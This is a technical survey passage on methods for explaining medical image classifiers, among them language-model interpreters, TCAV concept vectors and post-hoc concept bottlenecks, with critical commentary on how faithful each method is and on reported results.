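Many recent systems replace the LSTM with a general language model or a vision-language model, and give it no activations. In *From Pixels to Explanations*, Khokhar, Gravino and colleagues (2026) grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. They give LLaVA, a vision-language model, the retinal photograph, the predicted grade and the probability of each grade, and it writes a few sentences. If two classifiers output the same probabilities for a photograph, LLaVA gets the same prompt however differently the classifiers work, so its text can differ only by chance.

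The main prompt tells LLaVA to describe only findings that are clearly visible. The prompts printed with the example outputs are more leading, because they give the predicted grade, list signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and haemorrhages, and ask for findings that support the grade. For a healthy eye, LLaVA repeated the prompt's list almost word for word and said the signs were absent. For a moderate case, it wrote that the AI had predicted moderate retinopathy and that microaneurysms and haemorrhages characterise this disease, which is generally true of that grade, whatever the photograph shows.

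The scoring does little to penalise such text. One measure compares the output with a standard description of the grade. Another counts how many of ten retinal terms appear, so "no haemorrhages" scores the same as "haemorrhages". On this second measure, a biomedical version of LLaVA included 70% of the terms and a general version 60%. Khokhar and colleagues caution that including the terms does not guarantee faithfulness.

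When a prompt contains the diagnosis, the model can also easily invent findings to support it. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) found that four vision-language models often appeared to choose an answer before constructing visual findings to justify it. Given a question about a heart attack and a blank image, several models confidently described the findings of an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Newer models may do this less.

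Some groups add a heat map to the prompt. *KANEx* (Shailya, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) freezes the encoder of a chest X-ray classifier and replaces its head with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, so the decision it explains is f′. It applies the new head to each location separately to make a map, then gives LLaVA the X-ray with the map and the diagnosis. The text can now change when the map does, even if the diagnosis stays the same. But Shailya and colleagues measured faithfulness only for the maps. They scored the text by how well it matched explanations drawn from the patients' records, which rewards a correct description of the patient, as Gale and colleagues' loss does. The maps also localize poorly. With a vision transformer, their IoU with the reference boxes was below 0.08.

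*Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for ECGs that also includes an ECG-reading guide in every prompt to reduce invented findings. The guide may make the text more medically accurate, but it contains no information about the classifier.

*Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (Nguezet, Fute and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models write reports on brain MRIs without receiving the images. A program turns the heat map of a scan into an outline, looks up which brain regions the outline covers, and lists them in a file with the predicted tumour type. Grok 3, Mistral and LLaMA then write reports from the file. The text depends on the classifier through the prediction and the map, but it also depends on the tumour's true outline, because Nguezet and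 colleagues chose the cut-off for each heat map by searching for the value that best matched that outline. The true outline isn't available for a new patient. Even with this help, the best map method reached a mean IoU of only 0.259, yet the prompt treats the outlined area as the tumour. Nguezet and colleagues scored the reports on vocabulary, readability and coherence, without checking them against the classifier or the scan.

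*XMorph* (2026), also for brain tumours, gives GPT-5 a better prompt, containing the predicted class, the confidence and the input features with the largest SHAP values. SHAP values divide the classifier's score into contributions from its inputs, so a classifier that reached the same diagnosis from different features would produce a different prompt. If GPT-5 adds nothing of its own, its text can be about as faithful to the classifier as the SHAP values are. A reader can check the text against those values.

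### Interpreters that read the activations

In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) argue that training on human explanations produces text that is plausible but not faithful. They point out that explaining a classifier's mistakes this way would require people to explain its wrong answers, which differ from one classifier to the next.

Their own interpreter receives the activations and predictions of a frozen DenseNet-121 for chest X-rays and writes one sentence for each predicted diagnosis. Clinicians supply only five example sentences per diagnosis, which keep the text plausible. The rest of the training signal comes from the classifier. A small network turns each sentence's code back into an X-ray, and the classifier processes this artificial image. Training averages the resulting activations over the patient's sentences and penalizes their distance from the original activations.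 It also penalizes any change in the classifier's prediction for the diagnosis.

The training target now depends on the classifier, including its errors. If the classifier raises a false alarm for pneumonia, the interpreter has to write a sentence whose artificial X-ray leads to the same false alarm. This improves on Gale and colleagues' loss, but neither penalty requires the sentence to give the reason for the diagnosis. The activation penalty rewards information about everything in the activations, whether or not it affects the diagnosis, and a sentence can satisfy the prediction penalty just by naming the diagnosis. The small network also generates the X-ray from the 768 numbers that a decoder later turns into the sentence, and those numbers may contain details that the words leave out.

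To measure faithfulness, Rio-Torto and colleagues had another model, CheXagent, locate each sentence's content in the X-ray. They then blanked out that area and recorded whether the classifier's decision flipped. It flipped in 91.5% of cases for WeNLEX with a frozen classifier, and in 97.6% for an earlier interpreter trained on a full set of human explanations. The earlier interpreter also did better on their two other measures of faithfulness, but it was trained together with its classifier, so the results are not directly comparable. The flip test also seems to distinguish poorly between good and bad text, since a variant of WeNLEX without either penalty reached 94.7% even though its sentences were far more repetitive. Blanking out a large part of the lungs may flip the decision regardless of the sentence's content.

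*CAuSE* (2025) describes a related method for classifiers that combine several types of input. A language model receives the frozen classifier's hidden state and writes an explanation, and a copy of the classifier's head has to recover the original prediction from that explanation. *CAuSE* argues that a language model given only the raw input produces unfaithful text because it has no access to the classifier's internal state. Requiring this access is reasonable, but recovering the prediction is a weak test because, as in WeNLEX, the text can state the prediction outright.

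### Choosing phrases by their effect on the score

Other interpreters choose from a list of phrases instead of generating free text. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and phrases in one space. The simplest version learns a linear map from the classifier's representation to CLIP's space and outputs the phrases closest to the mapped image. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with a photograph that a classifier recognised as a cat. The closest phrase was "cushions", which were in the picture but had little to do with the classification. The paper's method, TEXTER, finds the units inside the classifier that contributed most to the score, generates an image that activates them strongly, and looks for phrases close to that image. For the cat, it found "whisker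 spots".

In a second method, FaithTrace, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, measure the effect of each phrase on the logit. Write z for the classifier's representation of the image and Wz + b for its position in CLIP's space. For a phrase t:

v_t = gradient, with respect to z, of the similarity between Wz + b and t

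I_t = (gradient of the class logit with respect to z) · v_t/|v_t|

Moving the representation along the vector v_t makes it resemble the phrase more, and I_t measures how fast the logit rises in that direction. FaithTrace outputs the phrases with the highest I_t.

For a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, I_t was negative for the top phrase in 39% of cases with simple CLIP matching, 25% with TEXTER and 4% with FaithTrace. FaithTrace's low figure is expected because it chooses phrases by this measure. In the 39% of cases with CLIP matching, the phrase that best matched the image pointed towards a lower score for the class it was meant to explain.

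Changing the classifier's weights changes the gradient and can change which phrases are chosen, even when the diagnosis stays the same. However, a phrase can strongly affect the score without being true of the image. If the head is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so the ranking depends largely on the class and the phrase. Some candidate phrases come from a vision-language model that is given the image, but others come from a language model that is given only the class name. A medical version might output "shifted trachea" for a collapsed lung because that finding would raise the score, even though this patient's trachea is in the normal place. The medical version would need a separate check that the finding is present.

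### Testing a description against the classifier

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, treat an explanation as a hypothesis, stated in words, that should predict a classifier's output. They tested one for a classifier that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using small patches of tissue slides. According to the explanation, aggressive tumour tissue and tumour growing into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it.

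GPT-4o described each of 132 patches, then used its description and the cancer explanation to predict whether the classifier's score was high or low. The AUROC was 0.62 on all patches and 0.79 on the 29 with the most extreme scores. An irrelevant explanation about cows and camels gave 0.55 on all patches, close to chance, so the cancer explanation contains some information about this classifier. But a much shorter explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, did about as well, at 0.62 and 0.77. Reversing the short explanation gave 0.38 and 0.11, which indicates that GPT-4o was following the text it received.

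A description can predict the score without naming its cause, because some tissue features usually occur together. Schirris and colleagues therefore also moved a window across the slides, so that one feature gradually entered the patch, and tracked the logit. Fat cells among tumour cells raised it consistently, as the explanation predicts. Healthy glands also often raised it, which contradicts the explanation, and immune cells raised it in some places but came with low scores in others. Each shift of the window also removes tissue at the opposite edge, so the new feature may not have caused the whole change.

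## Directions in the network that stand for clinical findings

FaithTrace gets the direction that stands for a phrase from CLIP. A clinician can instead define a direction with example images, such as retinal photographs with and without haemorrhages. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It needs the classifier's activations and gradients. Its explanations are global, meaning that they describe whether the score for a class tends to rise with a finding.

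### From example images to a score

The analyst first chooses the layer at which to split the classifier into h and g, where g_k gives the logit for class k. The rest takes five steps:

1. Collect one set of images that show the finding and a second set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the frozen classifier and record h(x) for each image.
3. Fit a linear classifier, a simple probe that separates the two sets with a flat boundary, v · h(x) + b = 0.
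4. Take the vector v, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the images with the finding, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
5. For every image of class k, compute the sensitivity S(x), the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along v:

S(x) = (gradient of g_k at h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of images of class k for which S(x) is above zero.

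Suppose the layer has only two activations and the vector for haemorrhages is (0.8, 0.6). For one patient the gradient is (0.6, −0.2), so the logit rises with the first activation and falls slightly with the second. This gives S = 0.6 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.6 = 0.36, and moving the activations by 0.1 along the vector would raise the logit by about 0.036. A second patient has the gradient (0.1, −0.4), which gives S = 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16, so the same move would lower the logit. If S is positive for 40 of 50 patients with severe disease, the TCAV score for haemorrhages is 0.8. The score depends only on how many patients have a positive S, so values of 0.36 and 0.0001 count equally. As with FaithTrace, a positive value does not mean that the finding is present in the image.

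Even two random sets of images produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They discard vectors that fail a two-sided t-test of whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) compare the scores with those of vectors fitted only to random images.

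This test is easy to pass. If the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 is more than four standard errors above 0.5, even though the finding raises the logit for only 52% of the images on average. All the runs also use the same images of the finding, so the test can't show whether another hospital's images would give a different vector.

The best early evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues knew roughly what the networks relied on. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, and varied how often the caption was right. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each one depended on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people looked at heat maps from two of the same networks, they correctly judged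 whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Two studies of diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy from level 0 (none) to level 4 (the most severe). For level 4, findings that doctors associate with it had high scores and an irrelevant finding had a low one. For level 1, however, a category of aneurysms that indicates a higher level had a relatively high score, and the classifier often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

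The level 1 result is more informative, because it raised a suspicion about the classifier that its errors seemed to support. A high score means that moving the activations in the direction for these aneurysms raises the logit for level 1. On its own, that would make the classifier grade moderate eyes as mild, but the reported error was grading mild eyes as moderate. The score is consistent with the classifier confusing the two levels, but it does not predict the direction of the confusion.

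The level 4 result shows only that the explanation agrees with doctors' criteria, which makes it plausible. Kim and colleagues list scars from laser treatment among the diagnostic concepts. These scars show that a doctor has already treated the eye, so a classifier could match the list and still rely on a shortcut, as the pneumothorax classifiers did with chest drains.

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, studied a DenseNet-121 in more detail. For each of six findings, they picked 45 photographs with it and 45 without. They balanced the other findings between the two sets so that the vector for haemorrhages would be less likely to stand for retinopathy in general. They drew 20 different negative sets per finding, computed the scores on 50 test photographs per level, and kept only findings that passed a t-test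 at the 5% level.

| Level | Findings with the highest TCAV scores | Agreement with the clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild) | microaneurysms | yes, the only finding expected |
| 2 (moderate) | abnormal small vessels within the retina (IRMA), soft exudates, microaneurysms | partly, since IRMA mainly belongs to level 3 |
| 3 (severe) | microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard and soft exudates, IRMA | yes |
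| 4 (proliferative) | newly grown vessels, then hard exudates and haemorrhages | yes |

The exception at level 2 has a convincing explanation. Storås and Sundgaard checked the data and found that several level 2 photographs did contain IRMA. The classifier also graded several level 3 eyes as level 2, as expected if IRMA raises the logit for level 2.

Only 49 photographs in the study had annotations of newly grown vessels, and the 45 examples used nearly all of them, leaving too few to check the vector on a fresh set. The researchers also tried cropping the example photographs to the area around the finding and saw no significant difference. They take this as a sign that full photographs are good enough, but concede that the crops may have removed too little. The minimum crop was 520 by 520 pixels, and the classifier's input was 620 by 620.

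Storás and Sundgaard compared TCAV with a concept bottleneck, which, like the knee osteoarthritis model, predicts the findings first and computes the level from them. On the combined test set, the ordinary classifier graded 81.2% of photographs correctly, a bottleneck with four findings 71.9%, and one with all six 24.8%. The bottlenecks did worse mostly because far fewer photographs had the labels needed to train them. On the one dataset with labels for the level and all six findings, accuracy averaged over the levels was about equal, at 55.2% for the ordinary classifier and 56.0% for the six-finding bottleneck.

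### Findings that come in degrees

Many properties that doctors use are measurements. Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, and dividing nuclei into "large" and "not large" would lose information. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaces the linear classifier with a linear regression. If c(x) is the average area of the nuclei in image x, the regression finds the vector v that makes v · h(x) as close as possible to c(x). This regression concept vector points towards larger nuclei, and the formula for S stays the same.

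They also replace the TCAV score with one that keeps the sign of the effect, the bidirectional relevance score:

Br = R² × (μ/σ)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of S over the test images. The last step divides the scores of all concepts by the largest absolute value among them, so that every score lies between −1 and 1.

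They tested this on a classifier that separates tumour from normal tissue in small patches of lymph node slides. They fitted the vectors on 300 patches of breast tissue in which people had outlined the nuclei. Texture contrast within the nuclei had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast pushed the output towards tumour. Texture correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels resemble each other, pushed it away from tumour, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The division always gives the strongest concept a Br of 1 or −1, so the −1 does not indicate a large effect.

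The factor R² was useful for the Euler number, a shape measure. The regression for the Euler number was so unstable that the vector was probably a random direction. Its TCAV score was still significant (p = 0.01), but its Br score was almost exactly zero (p = 1.0).

However, Br does not measure how strongly a concept affects the output, because multiplying every S by ten leaves μ/σ unchanged. A tiny but steady effect can therefore get a higher Br than a large one that varies between patients. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, note that Br becomes infinite if σ is zero. σ is zero whenever only averaging and a linear head follow the chosen layer and S is computed for the logit, because the gradient is then the same for every image.

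In the 2020 paper, the TCAV score for the area of nuclei was 0.34, so larger nuclei lowered the output for about two thirds of the images. Br was slightly positive, at 0.10, which suggests the opposite effect. The scores can differ in this way if a minority of images had large positive sensitivities. A pathologist who saw only one score could draw the wrong conclusion about the area of nuclei, which matters in grading.

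Graziani and colleagues also applied the method to retinopathy of prematurity, using measurements of how wide, curved and twisted the retinal vessels are. Their regressions explained up to 80% of the variation in average vessel diameter. Diameter can therefore be decoded from the representation, like displacement in the hip-fracture classifier. Br also includes the sensitivities because a measurement that can be decoded may not influence the decision.

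### One straight direction per finding

All these methods assume that a finding corresponds to one direction at the chosen layer, the same for every patient. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* lists this assumption among the pitfalls of TCAV, along with sensitivity to the quality, number and diversity of the examples. It describes TCAV as still largely confined to research.

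The assumption can fail even when the layer contains all the information about a finding. For example, haemorrhages might move an activation from 0 to 1 in pale retinas and from 0 to −1 in dark ones. A curved boundary would separate the haemorrhages from the healthy eyes, but no single cut-off would, and the sign of the fitted vector would depend on whether pale or dark retinas were more common among the examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes two methods that drop the assumption. Concept activation regions use curved boundaries, and concept gradients use non-linear functions of the activations.

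The probe's accuracy has to be measured on images that were not used to fit it, because large layers have enough activations to make a good fit on the example images likely by chance. The last grids of the cardiomegaly classifier hold 7 × 7 × 1,024 = 50,176 numbers. With 90 example images, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on separate images and found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier in later ones.

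Even an accurate probe can give a misleading vector. Suppose a haemorrhage raises only activation 1, and variations in lighting raise activations 1 and 2 equally. The best way to detect haemorrhages is to subtract activation 2 from activation 1, which cancels the effect of lighting, so the vector is about (0.71, −0.71). If the logit depends only on activation 2, with a gradient of (0, 1), then S is −0.71. The result would wrongly suggest that haemorrhages lower the score, although they do not change activation 2. Wenkmann and Garreau also describe a repair, pattern-based CAVs, which use the direction that best correlates with the strength of the concept. In this example, they would correctly give an S of roughly 0.

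Nicolson and colleagues show what can go wrong in a medical case. They trained a ResNet-50, another common image network, to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They then fitted vectors for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 images per concept. When the negative images were random, the probes for these features were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when experts had labelled the negative images as lacking the feature. Probes for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which have nothing to do with the disease, were 80–90% accurate.

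The TCAV scores still matched what a dermatologist would expect, with irregular and atypical features scoring highly for melanoma, and many of the scores were consistent across layers. The pattern was similar for both kinds of negative images, despite the difference in accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores. This weakens the retinopathy results too, because it shows that scores can agree with clinical criteria even when the vectors barely represent the findings.

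### The choice of layer

A CAV belongs to one layer, and Nicolson and colleagues asked whether the vectors for the same concept at two layers can have the same effect on the network. Let f be the part of the network between the layers, with activations a₁ at the earlier one and vectors v₁ and v₂. The vectors are consistent if, for every image,

f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. A real network is very unlikely to have this form. In a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, the vectors for stripes were not consistent between layers, and even a vector optimised for consistency left some error. The researchers suspect that each layer represents a different part of the concept.

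TCAV scores from different layers can therefore contradict each other. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with Elements, a collection of computer-drawn shapes they made for the purpose. For one class, a cross raised the class score at one layer and lowered it at the next, although the probes were over 93% accurate at both. Across the concepts and classes they tested, at least a quarter of the layers gave results that conflicted with the rest in 23% of cases for Elements and 14% for the everyday photographs. In the melanoma classifier, a ruler raised the class score at one layer and lowered it at a later one. The probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either result.

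Vectors for the same concept can disagree between layers, so one recommendation is to compute them at several layers and report them all. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to remove the disagreement. They compress each layer's vector to a common length, train a network to bring together the vectors for the same concept, and fuse these into one global vector. Decoders then translate the global vector back into each layer, where the TCAV score is computed as usual. When they tested the concept "polka dots" for the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the score across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. The fused vectors were also harder to manipulate. An attack designed to make dots look important raised the ordinary score at the targeted layer from 0.52 to 0.96, but raised the fused score only from 0.38 to 0.49.

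The fall in variation is weak evidence of better explanations, because training the fusion step directly penalises variation in the scores between layers. A vector that gave a score of 0.5 everywhere would minimise that penalty. If layers represent different parts of a concept, some of the variation is information about the network, and averaging hides it. He and colleagues tested GCAV only on networks for everyday photographs.

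### Related findings and position

The vector for one concept can also reflect other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on versions of the Elements dataset in which red and triangles occurred together increasingly often. Their vectors became more similar as a result, until they were almost as alike as two vectors for the same concept. The vector for red also pointed away from those for blue and green, since a shape can have only one colour. This entanglement, as they call it, can give a finding a high TCAV score merely because it accompanies another finding.

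The choice of negative images also affects what a vector stands for. In the melanoma study, the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels should have pointed in different directions. When both were computed with the same negative images, which showed neither kind of vessel, they were more similar to each other than to the vectors for most other concepts. Both probably stood for something like "visible vessels". A developer can detect this problem by comparing the vectors for related findings before computing any scores.

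The vector can also encode position. If the analyst keeps every grid location separate, as Kim and colleagues do, the vector has separate weights for each one. A vector fitted mostly to X-rays with air around the right lung might then respond poorly to air around the left. Nicolson and colleagues check for this by displaying the size of the weights at each location. In the melanoma classifier, the vectors for medical findings had most of their weight in the centre, because the photographs are centred on the lesion, but the vector for dark borders had most of its weight at the top. Randomly flipping the example images made the probe for dark borders more accurate but barely changed this imbalance.

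Averaging each grid, or taking its maximum, before fitting the vector removes information about position. Graziani and colleagues tried this on the tissue classifier in 2020. In the deepest layer they tested, taking the maximum raised R² from 0.43–0.50 to 0.60–0.70. But the vector can then no longer show whether the classifier treats a finding differently in different places, which Nicolson and colleagues could test with vectors fitted to one side of the image.

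### The choice of random examples

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much the results change when the analyst draws different random images. They proved, under fairly mild conditions, that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and that the variance of S for a single image falls at the same rate. Experiments on images, text and tables confirmed this. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew, so one run might give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5.

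The counting step causes this, because if S is close to zero for some images, a tiny change in the vector flips them from one side of the count to the other, however large N is. *α-TCAV* (2026) also attributes the problem to the hard choice between 0 and 1. Averaging over several runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs with modest numbers of random images, which is close to the 20 sets of 45 that Storås and Sundgaard used. *α-TCAV* notes that this takes more computing time and gives underconfident scores. For example, an image whose S is reliably positive with a precise vector may come out positive in only 80% of runs with noisier vectors.

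The problem is worst in the last layers of many classifiers. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* that when only averaging and a linear head follow a layer, S is the same for every image, so the TCAV score must be exactly 0 or 1. Which of the two it is depends only on the angle between the vector and the head's weights. If that angle is near 90 degrees, every image is a borderline case, and a new batch of random images can move the score from 0 to 1. With the default settings of Captum, a widely used software package, 95.8% of the scores in their study were exactly 0 or 1.

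They also tested TCAV on classifiers whose main concept they knew. They trained 16 networks, each to detect one of four skin features, on pairs of images that closely matched on the other features. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, the right feature had the highest score and that score differed significantly from the scores of random vectors. It passed for 11 of the 16 networks and failed for all four vision transformers. Captum's version of TCAV failed for all three networks they tried.

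When Rahman and colleagues retrained melanoma classifiers of the same design from a different random start, the TCAV rankings of the features had an average correlation of only 0.318. Most of this instability probably comes from TCAV rather than from real differences in what the classifiers learned, because a simple regression of their logits on measured skin features gave rankings that correlated at 0.976. In a network trained on shuffled melanoma labels, the largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical value for the real classifiers.

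## Sending the decision through named findings

TCAV can show that haemorrhages tend to raise a classifier's score, but not how much they contribute to one patient's score. A concept bottleneck can show this because it computes the diagnosis only from a short list of concept scores. The knee osteoarthritis model was trained with a bottleneck from the start, whereas a post-hoc concept bottleneck keeps a trained encoder frozen and replaces only the head.

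### A head that reads concept scores

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, first fit a concept activation vector cᵢ for each concept, from 50 images that show it and 50 that don't. These images need not come from the classifier's training data, so nobody has to label that data again. The score for concept i measures how far the representation extends along the vector:

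aᵢ(x) = (h(x) · cᵢ) / |cᵢ|²

They then train a new linear head on these scores and the true diagnoses:

s = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + b

A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, which leaves a clinician fewer to read.

Suppose the representation has two activations, (2, 1), and the vector for haemorrhages is (0.8, 0.6). The haemorrhage score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, and with a weight of 0.5 it adds 1.1 to the logit. Any part of the representation at right angles to all the concept vectors has no effect.

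Yuksekgonul and colleagues sent the decision of a classifier that separates malignant from benign skin lesions through eight concepts. The AUROC fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. In line with dermatology, the weights for a blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks counted towards malignancy, and the weight for regular streaks counted against it. On a second collection of skin images, the AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.736. The paper describes both results as matching the original model, which is fair only for the first.

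### Adding back what the concepts miss

To compensate for a short concept list, they add a residual predictor, a second linear head that reads the whole representation. They train it after freezing the concept head, so that it corrects the concept head's errors. This raised the AUROCs to 0.962 and 0.801.

However, both parts are linear in h(x), so they combine into one ordinary linear head. If r is the weight vector of the residual predictor, then

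s = (w₁c₁/|c₁|² + w₂c₂/|c₂|² + … + r) · h(x) + constant

For any choice of concept weights, even a random one, some residual r gives the same total, so recovering the original accuracy is not evidence that the concepts explain the decision. The residual's share of the score matters more. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that on everyday photographs the residual mostly changed predictions the concept head was unsure about. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) found that on chest X-rays it carried 35–79% of the decision margin. A clinician who read only the concept weights for these X-rays could miss most of the reason for a diagnosis.

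The residual also makes edits less effective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on photographs in which one object always appeared with another, such as tables with dogs. They then deleted the weight of the unwanted concept and rescaled the others. On photographs without that pairing, this raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points for the plain bottleneck but by only 5.8 points with a residual, because information about the unwanted concept could still reach the prediction through the residual.

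### Accuracy and fidelity

Because the new head learns from the true diagnoses, it can be just as accurate as the old one and still give different answers. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines an explanation's fidelity as the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the black box, and argues that fidelity matters more than accuracy when the aim is to approximate the black box.

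Accuracy only sets limits on fidelity. Two classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂ disagree on at least |e₁ − e₂| of the cases and at most e₁ + e₂, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. For example, two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of patients. Fidelity in this sense is also weaker than faithfulness, because two networks can give the same answer for every patient but base it on different evidence.

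A simple way to improve fidelity is to train the interpreter on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. *DiConStruct* (2024) does this with a concept explainer for bird photographs and fraud detection, and reports fidelity separately from concept accuracy.

### Carving rules out of a classifier

One set of weights may not suit every patient. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, assume that a classifier contains several simple rules, each valid for some of the images, plus a part that no rule explains. They extract the rules in rounds:

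1. A selector reads the concept scores c and either keeps an image or passes it on.
2. An expert, a small network from which a program can read off logical rules, learns to reproduce the classifier's output on the images the selector keeps.
3. The program subtracts the expert's logit from the classifier's. A new head on the frozen encoder learns to predict the difference, mainly for the images that no expert has covered, and becomes the black box for the next round.

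In round k, the loss for one image is

ℓ(f_(k−1)(x), g_k(c)) × π_k(c) × (1 − π₁(c)) × … × (1 − π_(k−1)(c))

Here ℓ compares the current black box with the expert g_k, and π_k(c) is the probability that the selector keeps the image. The other factors give the probability that all earlier selectors passed the image on. In each round, the selector must keep a minimum share of images, which prevents it from keeping only a few easy ones. The rounds stop once the experts cover 90% of the images or the remaining network becomes too inaccurate.

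*Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich, 2023) applied this approach to a DenseNet-121 and 220,763 chest X-rays. A program extracted 107 concepts from the radiology reports, and the researchers kept those that the frozen representation predicted with an AUROC above 0.7.

| Disease | Original classifier | Post-hoc bottleneck | Bottleneck with residual | Experts alone | Share of images covered by experts |
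|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 90% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 96% |
| Edema | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 92% |
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 97% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 93% |

Ghosh and colleagues compare AUROCs computed on different images when they write that the experts outperform the original classifier. The experts' AUROC excludes the images that no expert took, and the original classifier also did badly on those. With the final residual network included, so that every image is counted, the AUROC was 0.91 for effusion, 0.78 for pneumonia and 0.90 for pneumothorax, each 0.01 below the original. That is still a good result for a model that explains over 90% of its decisions with rules. But the images without a rule are the hardest, and a clinician would probably most want an explanation for those.

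Some of the rules also explain little. One expert identified an effusion (fluid in the pleural space around the lung) from the concepts "right pleural" and "pleural, unspecified". Radiologists mention the pleura mostly when something is wrong with it, so this rule nearly restates the diagnosis.

The experts learn from the classifier's outputs, which should make them more faithful to it than a head that learns from diagnoses. However, the published comparisons use AUROC, which does not measure how often an expert and the classifier agree on a patient.

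### Borrowing the concepts from BioMedCLIP

Labelling example images for every concept is slow. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) connect a network's features to clinical terms using BioMedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on about 15 million medical images paired with text. They fit an affine map, Wh(x) + b, from the frozen encoder's representation h(x) to BioMedCLIP's space. A concept layer turns the result into concept scores, and a linear head uses these to compute the diagnosis. For ovarian ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic, they chose 34 concepts from clinical records, such as solid components and ascites (fluid in the abdomen). For chest X-rays, they took ten from the reports.

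To explain or correct a diagnosis, a program looks for a small set of concept edits that changes the answer to a chosen target:

1. It computes the gradient of the target's logit with respect to each concept score and ranks the concepts by the size of the gradient.
2. It takes the top concept and sets its score to 0 and then to 1.
3. If neither setting changes the answer to the target, it takes the top two and tries all four combinations, then the top three with eight, up to a fixed limit.
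4. It returns the first combination that works.

The search can miss a smaller set, although Thapa and colleagues call its result minimal. Suppose the answer changes once the logit rises by 0.8. Concept A has a weight of 2 and a score of 0.95, and concept B has a weight of 1 and a score of 0.1. Setting B to 1 would be enough, because it adds 0.9. The program tries A first, since its gradient is larger, but setting A to 1 adds only 0.1. It then sets both to 1 and returns both.

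The paper also presents these edits as a way to separate causal from spurious concepts. An edit that changes the answer shows that the new head depends on that score, but not that the finding causes the disease or that the original classifier depended on it. The search also never checks whether the patient has the finding.

On the first ultrasound test set of 164 samples, the original ensemble of models had an accuracy of 0.890 and the concept model 0.850, a difference of about seven samples. On 644 samples from a different distribution, the concept model did slightly better, at 0.740 against 0.730. Thapa and colleagues then collected edits that had corrected wrong answers and trained the head further on the edited scores. Accuracy stayed at 0.850 on the first set and rose to 0.753 on the second. A small gain is to be expected, because the search stops only when the head already gives the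 right answer for the edited scores, so further training on them mostly reinforces what the head does.

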